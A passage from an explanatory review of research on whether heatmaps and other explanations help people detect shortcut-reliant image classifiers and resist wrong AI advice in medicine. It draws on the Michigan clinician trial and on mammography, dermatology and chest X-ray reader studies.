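These results show that a heatmap can contain evidence of a shortcut that isn't in the picture, at least for simple shapes. But Cardozo and colleagues found that people often can't see this evidence. Their classifier could use it because it was trained on the maps of 140 models whose shortcuts were known. An auditor with a single commercial model has no comparable set of maps to learn from.

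### What people conclude from the maps

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. Each saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With plain gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the shortcut model and 4 for a normal model. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Because everyone saw heatmaps, the study can't show how people would have rated the models without them.

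The 2022 study added that comparison. Its 200 participants were not clinicians, but about half had trained a machine learning model before. They again judged a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw either SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or concept scores for properties named in advance. The researchers told half of the groups that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

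| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations worked for people who hadn't been told about the cues. That seems a little too negative. The typical participant approved of the shortcut model without an explanation (4) but was undecided with SmoothGrad (3), although an undecided tester doesn't stop a faulty model from going on sale. The normal model's rating stayed at 4, so the heatmaps didn't simply make people more critical of everything.

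When people had heatmaps, warning them about possible cues did not change the median rating. Only the group with both the warning and concept scores leaned towards rejection. A concept score can name and quantify a cue that people have been warned about, whereas with a heatmap they have to recognise the cue themselves.

A one-point difference between medians is weak evidence. People who had been told about the cues but saw only predictions rated the shortcut model higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain unless the difference was noise or the shortcut model's predictions looked better. The drop with SmoothGrad was statistically significant only among people who hadn't been told about the cues. It is also unclear how the result carries over to medicine. Anyone can see that a hospital tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed, but judging whether a mark on an X-ray is relevant takes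 training, so only a trial with practising clinicians can answer the question.

### Looking at many heatmaps together

A heatmap explains one prediction, but the claim that a model relies on a watermark covers every image with a watermark, as *ExSum* (2022) points out. People generalize from a few heatmaps without noticing that they are doing so. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), two skin-lesion models both had an AUC of 85%, and several heatmaps suggested that one of them was using the dark corners of the photographs. The study had little data, and it warns that inspecting heatmaps by eye will probably become impractical for large test sets.

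Someone who looks at only a few heatmaps may miss an uncommon cue. If a marker appears in 5% of images, a person who looks at 20 randomly chosen heatmaps has a 64% chance of seeing at least one image with the marker. If it appears in 1%, the chance is 18%, and the person would have to look at about 300 heatmaps to raise it to 95%. Even if the sample includes an image with the marker, the heatmap has to highlight the marker and the person has to notice it.

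Software can do some of this work by grouping similar heatmaps to reveal strategies that a model uses repeatedly. Achara and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Lapuschkin and colleagues that does this. Suppose that 60 maps out of 1,000 have their colour in the bottom left corner. A reviewer might dismiss them as exceptions if they were scattered through the set, but would be more likely to check those images for a shared marker after seeing the maps grouped together. Nobody has to suspect a marker beforehand, though a person still has to decide whether a group reflects a shortcut or a sign of disease. Achara and colleagues object that the method offers no statistical test of whether a model relies on a particular shortcut.

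*Attri-Net* (2024) is a later paper on the network that Sun and colleagues tested. The network can produce one picture for each disease, showing the features it generally uses to detect that disease. After it was trained on X-rays with the text "CXR-ROOM1" planted in the images of enlarged hearts, the text was legible in its picture for that condition. An auditor could have read it without first suspecting a tag or choosing a patient whose X-ray contained one. The text also appeared faintly in the picture for oedema, although nobody had planted it for that condition. The paper attributes this to the two conditions often occurring together, so a shortcut for one diagnosis can spread to another.

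Pooling also works with vision transformers, whose attention heads determine how much weight each patch of the image gets at each stage of processing. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) compared attention to the lungs with attention to the corners of chest X-rays, where annotations often appear. One head favoured the corners in 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays and 79% of 200 NIH X-rays. Two other transformers each had a head that did so in at least 80% of the COVID-19 images. A consistent pattern over hundreds of images is more convincing than a few maps. However, a head can attend to a corner without the final score depending on that corner, so an auditor would still need to test whether the model relies on a shortcut.

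### OSCAR, step by step

The most developed pooling method is probably OSCAR, which Achara and colleagues published in December 2025. This is their comparison of the audited model's heatmaps with those of a model that predicts sex and a disease model trained on data balanced by sex. The software first ranks the regions of each image by their average heatmap value. It then takes each region's median rank over all the test images, which gives one ranking per model. Finally, it calculates a partial correlation, which measures how closely the audited model's ranking matches the sex model's after removing whatever both share with the balanced model. If A is the audited model, S the sex model and B the balanced model, and r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, then:

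partial correlation = (r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) ÷ √((1 − r_AB²) × (1 − r_SB²))

If r_AS is 0.45, r_AB is 0.9 and r_SB is 0.5, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. The audited model then resembles the sex model no more than their correlations with the balanced model would predict, and both may simply focus on the chest. If r_AS is 0.8, r_AB is 0.6 and r_SB is 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.5 ÷ √0.48, or about 0.72, so the audited model shares something with the sex model that the balanced model lacks.

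Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR by building a strong link between sex and pleural effusion into a training set of 10,000 chest X-rays. It had 4,975 images of women with an effusion and 4,975 of men without one, but only 25 of women without one and 25 of men with one. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another, depending on how they divided the images. The correlation fell towards zero as they made the training data more balanced. A similar experiment on brain scans, with Alzheimer's disease as the diagnosis, gave a partial correlation of 0.89.

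The experiment also shows that checking whether a model contains information about sex isn't enough to tell whether it uses that information. A simple classifier could predict sex from either model's internal features, with an AUC of 0.924 for the skewed model and 0.909 for the balanced one. The heatmap rankings helped to show which model was using the information.

OSCAR can also map how much each region contributes to the partial correlation. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the shortcut, the regions that contributed most were around the lower face. On the chest X-rays, they were spread over much of the image. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the reason.

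To test whether these regions mattered, the researchers reduced the regions' influence on the trained model and measured its accuracy in the worst-performing combination of sex and diagnosis. For one network, this raised accuracy from 21% to 75% on the celebrity photographs, but only from 26% to 30% on the chest X-rays. For the other network, accuracy on the X-rays fell slightly. So OSCAR could detect that the X-ray models used sex, but its maps helped little in correcting them.

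The significance test may treat chance agreement as significant too often. It estimates how often two rankings would agree by chance by shuffling the regions thousands of times. But neighbouring regions of a smooth heatmap tend to have similar ranks, and shuffling destroys that pattern, so real maps may agree by chance more often than shuffled ones. The steady fall in the correlation as the training data became more balanced is stronger evidence that the method works.

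OSCAR also needs images that line up with one another. Chest X-rays roughly do, but a shortcut whose position varies between patients, such as a drain, would be harder to find. The method suits developers better than hospitals that buy a finished product, because the auditor needs labelled training data and has to train two extra models.

### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a shortcut

An auditor who suspects a particular cue can choose images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues advise making the heatmap for the class associated with the cue, such as pre-puberty for the hand X-rays. If the heatmap highlights the tag, that supports the suspicion, provided that the same method doesn't also highlight the tag for a model known to ignore it. OSCAR serves a similar purpose for attributes that people can't see in the image.

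Discovery is harder to test, partly because a cue can be unknown in two ways. In their measure for unknown cues, Adebayo and colleagues assume that the auditor sees only images without the cue. In practice, an auditor who knows nothing about a tag may still see it repeatedly, because it is in many of the test images. This is roughly what happened in the University of Washington's audit of COVID-19 models, where the heatmaps drew attention to text and arrows. Grouping similar heatmaps and using Attri-Net's pictures for each disease make this kind of discovery more likely, but mainly for visible cues that stay in roughly the same position. None of these experiments shows a person using a heatmap to discover a shortcut based on a blurred background or scanner noise.

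Once an auditor suspects a specific cue, a heatmap may not be the best way to check it. Adebayo and colleagues showed that their models relied on the tag by adding it to new images and counting how many predictions changed. An auditor can run the same test, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a heatmap.

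## Showing clinicians a biased model with and without heatmaps

The most direct test of whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model's shortcuts is a randomised trial from the University of Michigan, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in *JAMA* in December 2023 as *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They deliberately built models that relied on shortcuts, gave clinicians the models' predictions, and showed about half of the clinicians heatmaps as well. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of their models as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. Nobody had established whether this transparency would help clinicians catch a model's errors.

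### The patients and the biased models

The 457 participants were hospitalists (doctors who look after patients on hospital wards), nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each assessed nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term narrowing of the airways) were each contributing. They judged each condition separately because a patient could have more than one.

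The first two vignettes included no model and measured each clinician's baseline. The next six showed a model's score, from 0 to 100, for each condition. Three used a standard model and three a biased one, and participants didn't know which kind they were seeing. In the last vignette, a hypothetical colleague gave advice. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see the scores alone and 226 to see heatmaps as well.

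Each participant encountered one of three biased models. A copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah gives the rules:

- One always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.
- One always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- One always gave a high score for COPD if the X-ray had been through a particular image filter.

The scores for the other two conditions came from the standard model. All three shortcuts are diffuse cues, so a heatmap has no distinct object to highlight. Age and obesity are also real risk factors, so a false alarm for pneumonia in an 85-year-old would not look absurd.

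The heatmaps were made with Grad-CAM and appeared only for scores above 50. The rules could produce only false alarms, so every error they caused came with a heatmap. This makes the clinician's task easier than it is with chest drains, where the harmful error is a miss. In this trial, a score low enough to miss a disease would have come with no heatmap.

For the pneumonia rule, the team trained a model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. In one example the university published, the heatmap highlights the collarbones, other chest bones and spine of a patient who didn't have pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered the maps obvious, because all the colour fell on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis. They expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the model. Real heatmaps are often much less clear, so the trial mostly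 avoided the problem of maps that fail to show the fault.

### How much accuracy the heatmaps restored

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
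| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it. The registration defines accuracy as the share of all judgements that were correct, but each biased model was biased on only one condition in three. If the published figures follow that definition, clinicians' accuracy on that condition probably fell by more than the reported 11.3 points.

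Most of the loss was in specificity, and heatmaps did little to restore it, according to The Hospitalist. Clinicians followed the model's false alarms and diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have. On a ward, this could mean antibiotics for someone without pneumonia or diuretics for someone without heart failure.

Clinicians' accuracy fell 2.3 points less with heatmaps than without them (the table gives 2.2 because of rounding). The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have made the loss slightly worse, had no effect, or recovered as much as 7.2 of the 11.3 points, nearly two thirds. Even with heatmaps, accuracy with the biased model remained below baseline, by 4.9 points at the favourable end of its interval.

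Even a benefit of 2.3 percentage points would be worth having. With three judgements per patient, it means about one more correct judgement for every 14 or 15 patients. But to distinguish a true effect that small from zero, a trial would need a confidence interval less than half as wide. That would require more than four times as many participants, or over 2,000 clinicians.

If the heatmaps had exposed the fault, they should have helped much more with the biased model than with the standard one. Clinicians who saw heatmaps improved by 1.5 points more than those who didn't with the standard model, and by 2.3 points more with the biased model. That 0.8-point difference is far too small to be meaningful in a trial of this size. So even if the 2.3-point benefit is real, it may have nothing to do with catching the bias, and may have come from clinicians looking at the X-rays for longer when they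 had heatmaps.

Later papers don't always report both results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the trial as evidence that explanations failed to help clinicians recognise the bias, and gives the 9.1-point fall with explanations. It omits the 11.3-point fall without them, so a reader could easily conclude that the heatmaps caused the harm.

### Why the clinicians may have followed the model

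AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants didn't know AI could be systematically biased based on patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used a clinical decision support tool before. Someone who doesn't know that a pneumonia model might be detecting age instead has little reason to treat a highlighted collarbone as a warning, and may assume the model has found something they can't see.

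Jabbour and colleagues suggest this lack of knowledge as one explanation, Healthcare Dive reports. They also suggest that clinicians may need more training and experience with heatmaps, or that pictures describe a model's behavior poorly and text might work better. The trial didn't test any of these ideas. Training may need to involve more than a brief warning. In the 200-person dog-breed experiment, telling people about possible cues didn't change the median ratings of those who had heatmaps.

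It is also unclear at which step the clinicians failed. The registered outcomes were the accuracy of diagnoses and of treatment choices, not whether clinicians recognized a biased model. Yet Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes the trial paper as stating that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". A clinician could have noticed the colour on the bones, concluded that the model was faulty, and still have been swayed by a high score. Another could have ignored the model and got the diagnosis wrong anyway, as clinicians did in 27% of judgements without any model. The result shows that heatmaps didn't protect the diagnoses well enough, but not how many clinicians recognized that the model was biased. One extra question after each vignette could have measured this.

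### How far the result carries

The trial recruited clinicians who treat respiratory failure rather than radiologists. This is the right group for a tool meant for the ward. Radiologists might do better because they know more precisely which parts of an X-ray bear on pneumonia, and The Hospitalist lists this among the study's limitations. But they might still not realise that the model was using age.

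The trial was a web survey in which wrong answers harmed nobody, so participants may have followed the model more readily than they would have at work. But the usual time pressure on clinicians will probably make such errors worse, according to an editorial led by Rohan Khera of Yale University and quoted by AuntMinnie. It is unclear which effect is larger.

A stronger objection is that participants had almost no chance to find a pattern. Each saw three vignettes from the biased model, mixed with three from a standard model that worked reasonably well. To discover the pneumonia rule, they had to connect the colour on the bones with the patients' ages over at most three cases. An auditor could compare hundreds of heatmaps with the patients' ages. The trial is therefore good evidence about clinicians judging one patient at a time, but provides little evidence about whether heatmaps are useful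 in an audit.

The rules were also cruder than most real shortcuts. A model that flags every patient over 80 should be easier to catch than one that combines age with real signs of pneumonia. If clinicians struggled with the crude model even when its heatmaps were obvious, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a subtle one, although a subtle one would probably mislead them less often.

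As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or reanalysis of the trial. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), the same team's next study of respiratory failure, again found that wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy, but it didn't include heatmaps. The comparison with and without heatmaps therefore rests on the first trial alone.

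### Three radiologists and a model that used chest drains

Also, no study appears to have asked clinicians directly to name the shortcut behind an imaging model's output. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies of heatmaps, reports that people can't always tell whether a model used the intended features or forbidden ones, such as captions on the image.

The closest medical study is probably *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, by Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023). They trained a vision transformer to detect pneumothorax and made heatmaps for it with Grad-CAM and with a method that combines the attention from all the transformer's layers. When they looked through the maps, they found that both methods sometimes highlighted a chest drain instead of the collapsed lung, a shortcut that nobody had planted.

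Three radiologists then assessed 160 X-rays, 110 of which showed a pneumothorax. They answered once after seeing each X-ray with the model's prediction, and again after seeing a heatmap. Their sensitivity rose from 64% to 65%, and their specificity stayed at 84%. In a discussion afterwards, they said the heatmaps had helped them judge the model's strengths and weaknesses, including its focus on drains.

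So the radiologists apparently recognised the shortcut, but this hardly affected their answers. Their scores on the X-rays the model got wrong can be calculated from the published totals. On the 30 false alarms, the three radiologists gave 70 correct answers out of 90 both before and after seeing the heatmaps. On the 40 X-rays where the model missed a pneumothorax, correct answers rose from 49 to 51 out of 120, though ten of those X-rays came with artificial maps instead of the model's own. Some answers may have changed in both directions and cancelled out, and not every false alarm involved a drain. But if the heatmaps had given the radiologists good grounds for rejecting false alarms, their score on those X-rays should have risen.

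The study is too small to settle much. The three radiologists were among the paper's authors, so they may have known about the drains beforehand. They committed to an answer before seeing each heatmap, which may have made them reluctant to change it. They also never read the X-rays without the model's prediction, so it is unclear how much the predictions had misled them before they saw the heatmaps. Wollek and colleagues conclude that heatmaps help both developers and radiologists detect a model's biases. Their own discovery of the drains supports the claim about developers, but they base the claim about radiologists on a remark in a discussion.

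### What radiologists see in the highlighted area

A radiologist has to decide what the highlighted area of a heatmap contains before rejecting a model's output because of it. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, studied this step with 36 radiologists, who had 11.5 years of experience on average. The AI classified lung CT scans as benign or malignant. In the 20 cases used, the AI misclassified three of the ten benign cases and two of the ten malignant ones.

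The researchers made the heatmaps by occlusion. The radiologists drew boxes around the highlighted areas and described them in the terms they would use in a report, producing 1,009 descriptions of 41 areas. They agreed completely on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five areas (12%).

That figure makes the disagreement look worse than it was. Each area averaged about 25 descriptions. If every radiologist independently had a 95% chance of choosing the usual label, all 25 would still agree only 28% of the time. Average agreement was around 70% for cases the AI had classified correctly, 66% for benign cases it had got wrong, and 50% for malignant cases it had got wrong. Those differences could be due to chance. Still, at 50% to 70% agreement, two radiologists could easily look at the same patch of colour and disagree about what the AI had used.

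Agreement was almost perfect for several blood vessels and for one area around the ribs and diaphragm. This is encouraging for finding shortcuts because it suggests that radiologists can reliably recognise heatmap colour on normal anatomy, even if they disagree about nodules.

The descriptions gave more reason to reject the AI's answer for some kinds of error than for others. Descriptions of the two cancers the AI missed did not differ significantly from those of the cancers it caught. Terms that suggest cancer, such as "irregular" and "spiculated" (having spiky edges), also distinguished the missed cancers from the benign cases the AI classified correctly. Gandomkar and colleagues infer from this that radiologists might be able to disregard a false "benign". That is plausible, but with only two missed cancers, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they looked the same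 as the caught ones.

The three false alarms gave less reason to reject the AI. Most descriptions called the highlighted areas nodules. Terms such as "adenocarcinoma" (a common type of lung cancer), "spiculated" and "lobulated" were more frequent than for the other benign cases, although each appeared in only a few descriptions. The radiologists also used "solid" and "circumscribed", which suggest a benign nodule, more often than for the cancers that the AI had caught. So the descriptions fell between benign and malignant, and a radiologist relying on them might well have accepted the false alarm.

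The radiologists knew the AI's answer when they wrote their descriptions, which may have influenced their wording, and they saw only one slice of each scan. Gandomkar and colleagues didn't ask them whether they would accept the AI's answer, or compare their descriptions with ones written without heatmaps. The researchers also didn't trace any of the five errors to a shortcut. The false alarms look more like ordinary mistakes about nodules that were hard to classify. In such cases, the heatmap highlights the right place, but the radiologist still has to work out whether the nodule is cancer.

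## How heatmaps change reliance on wrong advice

Most of the wrong advice that clinicians get from a working product probably consists of ordinary errors, such as mistaking a benign nodule for cancer. Several research teams have tested whether heatmaps help clinicians reject wrong advice. They used reader studies, experiments in which people interpret a fixed set of cases under different conditions, such as with and without a heatmap.

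A reader study has to report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, because the average can hide an increase in overreliance. Suppose a heatmap makes readers follow the model more often, which raises their accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model is right and lowers it by 20 points when it is wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, average accuracy still rises by 2.5 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20).

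### Wrong advice without heatmaps

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured overreliance among radiologists who saw an AI's suggestions without explanation. The suggestions used BI-RADS, a standard scale for mammograms on which 1 means nothing abnormal and 5 means very probably cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, reports the share of mammograms that these radiologists graded correctly.

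| Radiologists' experience | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, more experienced radiologists did much better, but even the most experienced gave the wrong grade more than half the time. The radiologists never graded the mammograms without the AI, so the gap between the columns combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

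Some of the harm from wrong advice occurs before a reader has weighed it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which Adnan Taib's group at the University of Nottingham tracked readers' eyes as they used AI to read mammograms. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. A heatmap could help only if it drew their eyes back to the cancer. But when a model misses a cancer, the heatmap may highlight somewhere else, or the software may show no heatmap at all, as happened with low scores in the University of Michigan trial.

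### A mammography study that favours heatmaps

The most favorable result for heatmaps comes from *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), a study by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, first alone, then with an AI's recommendation, and finally with the recommendation and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The sessions were at least a month apart.

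AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, making them wrong but plausible, without telling the radiologists. In half of these cases, the radiologists saw the advice before making a decision, and the researchers counted how often they followed it. In the other half, the radiologists read the mammogram before seeing the advice, and the researchers counted how often they changed a correct answer to match it.

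| | Followed wrong advice shown first | Dropped a correct answer for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without heatmaps | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 61 of 180 (33.9%) |
| With heatmaps | 32 of 180 (17.8%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Heatmaps appear to have halved both kinds of error. The two least experienced radiologists had the largest drop in the first kind, from 41.7% to 20.0%. On the mammograms with unchanged advice, the radiologists' accuracy was 90.1% with the AI and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% when they read alone, so they didn't simply become more dismissive of the AI.

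The most obvious weakness is the order of the sessions. All six radiologists saw the heatmaps last, after reading every mammogram twice. A month's break makes individual images harder to remember, but it doesn't remove the effect of practice. Each radiologist had also seen 60 altered recommendations in the second session. Anyone who noticed that the AI was often slightly off would have been more careful in the third session, with or without heatmaps. If half of the radiologists had seen the heatmaps in the second session instead, the team could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of session order. The accuracy figures have the same problem because they compare the first session with the third.

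**The heatmaps may have revealed the right answer.** AuntMinnieEurope describes changes to the recommendations but not to the heatmaps. If the team didn't change the heatmaps, they still showed how the model had reached its original recommendations. Suppose the model graded a mass as 4 (suspicious) and the researchers changed this to 3 (probably benign). A strong red patch on a mass rated 3 would give clinicians a reason to look again. When a model makes its own mistake, the heatmap gives no such clue, because it comes from the same calculation as the answer.

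How much an unaltered heatmap revealed about the model's grade would depend on the display. If the software scaled each map separately, as many displays do, a mass the model graded as 3 could look as red as one it graded as 4. The heatmap would then be a weak clue to the grade, and the heatmaps' effect would be harder to explain this way.

**The estimated effect is also smaller after adjustment than in the raw counts.** The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. The odds of following wrong advice shown first were 65 ÷ 115, or 0.57, without heatmaps and 32 ÷ 148, or 0.22, with them. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.38. In the team's statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, the odds ratio was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). That ratio would reduce the 36.1% rate without heatmaps to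 about 24%, a drop of about a third instead of a half. The odds ratio for radiologists dropping correct answers was 0.41 from the raw counts and 0.61 after adjustment.

The adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 is closer to 1 than the raw ratio of 0.38. This is unexpected, because adjusting for some radiologists and mammograms being more prone to error usually moves an odds ratio further from 1. The statistical model may have also adjusted for something else that changed between sessions and explained part of the improvement, or it may have used more data than the 360 readings in these counts. If those readings were independent, they would give an interval of about 0.23 to 0.62 around the raw ratio, which is twice as wide as the published interval on the logarithmic scale normally used for ratios. Reading the same mammograms in both sessions narrows the interval somewhat, but probably not by half.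 The adjusted and raw ratios may therefore not measure quite the same thing, and 0.56 is the safer one to quote.

It is also hard to tell how often the radiologists were following the AI, because radiologists often disagree by one category and some would have chosen the altered grade anyway. The cases they read before seeing the AI's grade are better evidence, because the radiologists had given the right grade and then changed it. The consequences would also depend on the grthe grades involved. Grades 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy, while a 3 usually leads to another scan some months later, so changing a 4 to a 3 could delay a cancer diagnosis, but changing a 5 to a 4 might make little difference.

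Half of the 200 mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and the system gave wrong advice 30% of the time, a rate few hospitals would accept. Pesapane and colleagues say the study shows that heatmaps can reduce errors caused by wrong advice, but does not estimate how often those errors happen in practice.

### Heatmaps in skin diagnosis

Heatmaps had almost no effect in a much larger experiment with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

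The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One showed only the model's prediction and its confidence. The others each added a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the predicted diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that could analyse images. Half the participants diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's output, and half saw the output first.

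The lay people had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The model was right about ten and wrong about two, and the researchers had not introduced either error. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, once they saw the model's output.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
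| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This would be expected if they made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell good advice from bad. Heatmaps showed this pattern least, and results with them were within a point of those with the prediction alone.

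On average, the heatmap group's accuracy still rose by 5.4 points ((10 × 9.5 − 2 × 15.3) ÷ 12), because 10 of the 12 predictions were right. If the AI had been wrong about half of the photographs, the same changes would have lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

The study was too small to rule out that heatmaps made wrong advice several points more or less harmful. Its 623 participants were split across eight combinations of display and order, which left about 78 who diagnosed the photographs before seeing heatmaps. Each saw two wrong predictions, so the −15.3 is based on roughly 156 answers.

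The written explanations probably misled people the most because the researchers gave GPT-4V the imaging model's diagnosis and asked it for supporting reasons based on the photograph. GPT-4V therefore produced reasons for wrong diagnoses as readily as for right ones, and its text was unrelated to how the imaging model had reached its answer. In one example, the imaging model misclassified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the diagnosis by pointing out that the mole's two halves didn't match.

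People also seem to find a poor heatmap easier to ignore than poor text. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people's accuracy improved by 11.7 points more with text than with a heatmap. Ignoring a poor heatmap is a disadvantage when the AI is right, but it could protect people when the AI is wrong.

### Did the physicians resist the AI's errors?

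The physicians had a harder task. They entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, most of which showed one of four conditions that doctors often struggle to diagnose on dark skin. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever display they saw.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors. Zewe's MIT News report, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, "so a bad explanation gets caught".

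The physicians' low starting accuracy makes this hard to accept. Wrong advice could lower accuracy only when a physician started with the right diagnosis. A physician whose first choice was wrong and who switched to the AI's wrong answer still scored zero for that photograph, despite having followed the AI.

Wrong advice could have lowered accuracy on very few answers. About 19 physicians diagnosed the photographs before seeing heatmaps, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, giving about 48 answers. If 11.5% of these were right beforehand, only five or six could have become wrong. So the study shows that wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy only slightly, but it doesn't show that they recognised the advice as wrong. Comparing their diagnoses with the AI's would show how often they had adopted its errors.

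The comparison with 320 medical students is somewhat better evidence that experience matters, because the students did the same task as the physicians and relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

Physicians' confidence rose by 2.8 percentage points with heatmaps (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.1) and by 3.5 points with written explanations. It did not rise significantly with the other two displays, but that doesn't prove that the displays differ in their effect on confidence. The prediction alone improved accuracy the most, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 for written explanations, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Still, the heatmaps seem to have made physicians slightly more confident without improving their diagnoses more than the prediction alone did.

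Xu and colleagues also examined whether the physicians were more confident when they were right. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy less well with displays that had no written explanation. The analysis grouped heatmaps with similar images and bare predictions, so it doesn't show that heatmaps were responsible.

### Boxes and written explanations

Prinster and colleagues (*Radiology*, 2024) showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some of the advice came with a box around the part of the image that supposedly supported it, and some came with similar images from earlier patients. Like a heatmap, a box marks a place on the image, but these boxes didn't come from a model's calculations. The experiment therefore tests how persuasive a marked place is, regardless of whether the mark reflects how a model reached its advice.

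When the advice was right, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with similar images. They accepted advice with boxes more readily, whether it was right or wrong. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the boxes may not have made wrong advice more harmful. But they did not reliably protect physicians from it, since those who saw boxes still answered about three quarters of these cases incorrectly.

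Susanne Gaube's group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich also marked chest X-rays, but all of its advice was correct. Internal medicine and emergency physicians improved significantly when AI advice came with marks on the X-ray, while radiologists improved only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. This is good evidence that marks help less specialised doctors use sound advice. The study did not measure overreliance, however, and the doctors who benefited most may also be the most easily misled by wrong advice.

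Kayser and colleagues looked at whether the explanation itself was correct. In 2024, they gave 85 doctors and medical students advice on chest X-rays, accompanied by heatmaps, written explanations or both. Written explanations alone led to considerable overreliance, and adding heatmaps reduced it. One plausible reason is that a heatmap lets the reader check the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap highlights the right shoulder, the reader has a reason to doubt both.

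They also found that explanations were most useful when their correctness matched that of the advice. A correct explanation encourages the reader to accept right advice, and an obviously incorrect one encourages them to reject wrong advice. A mismatch does harm, such as when a sensible explanation accompanies a wrong diagnosis. To reduce overreliance, explanations would therefore have to look worse when the advice is wrong, and making all of them more convincing would not help.

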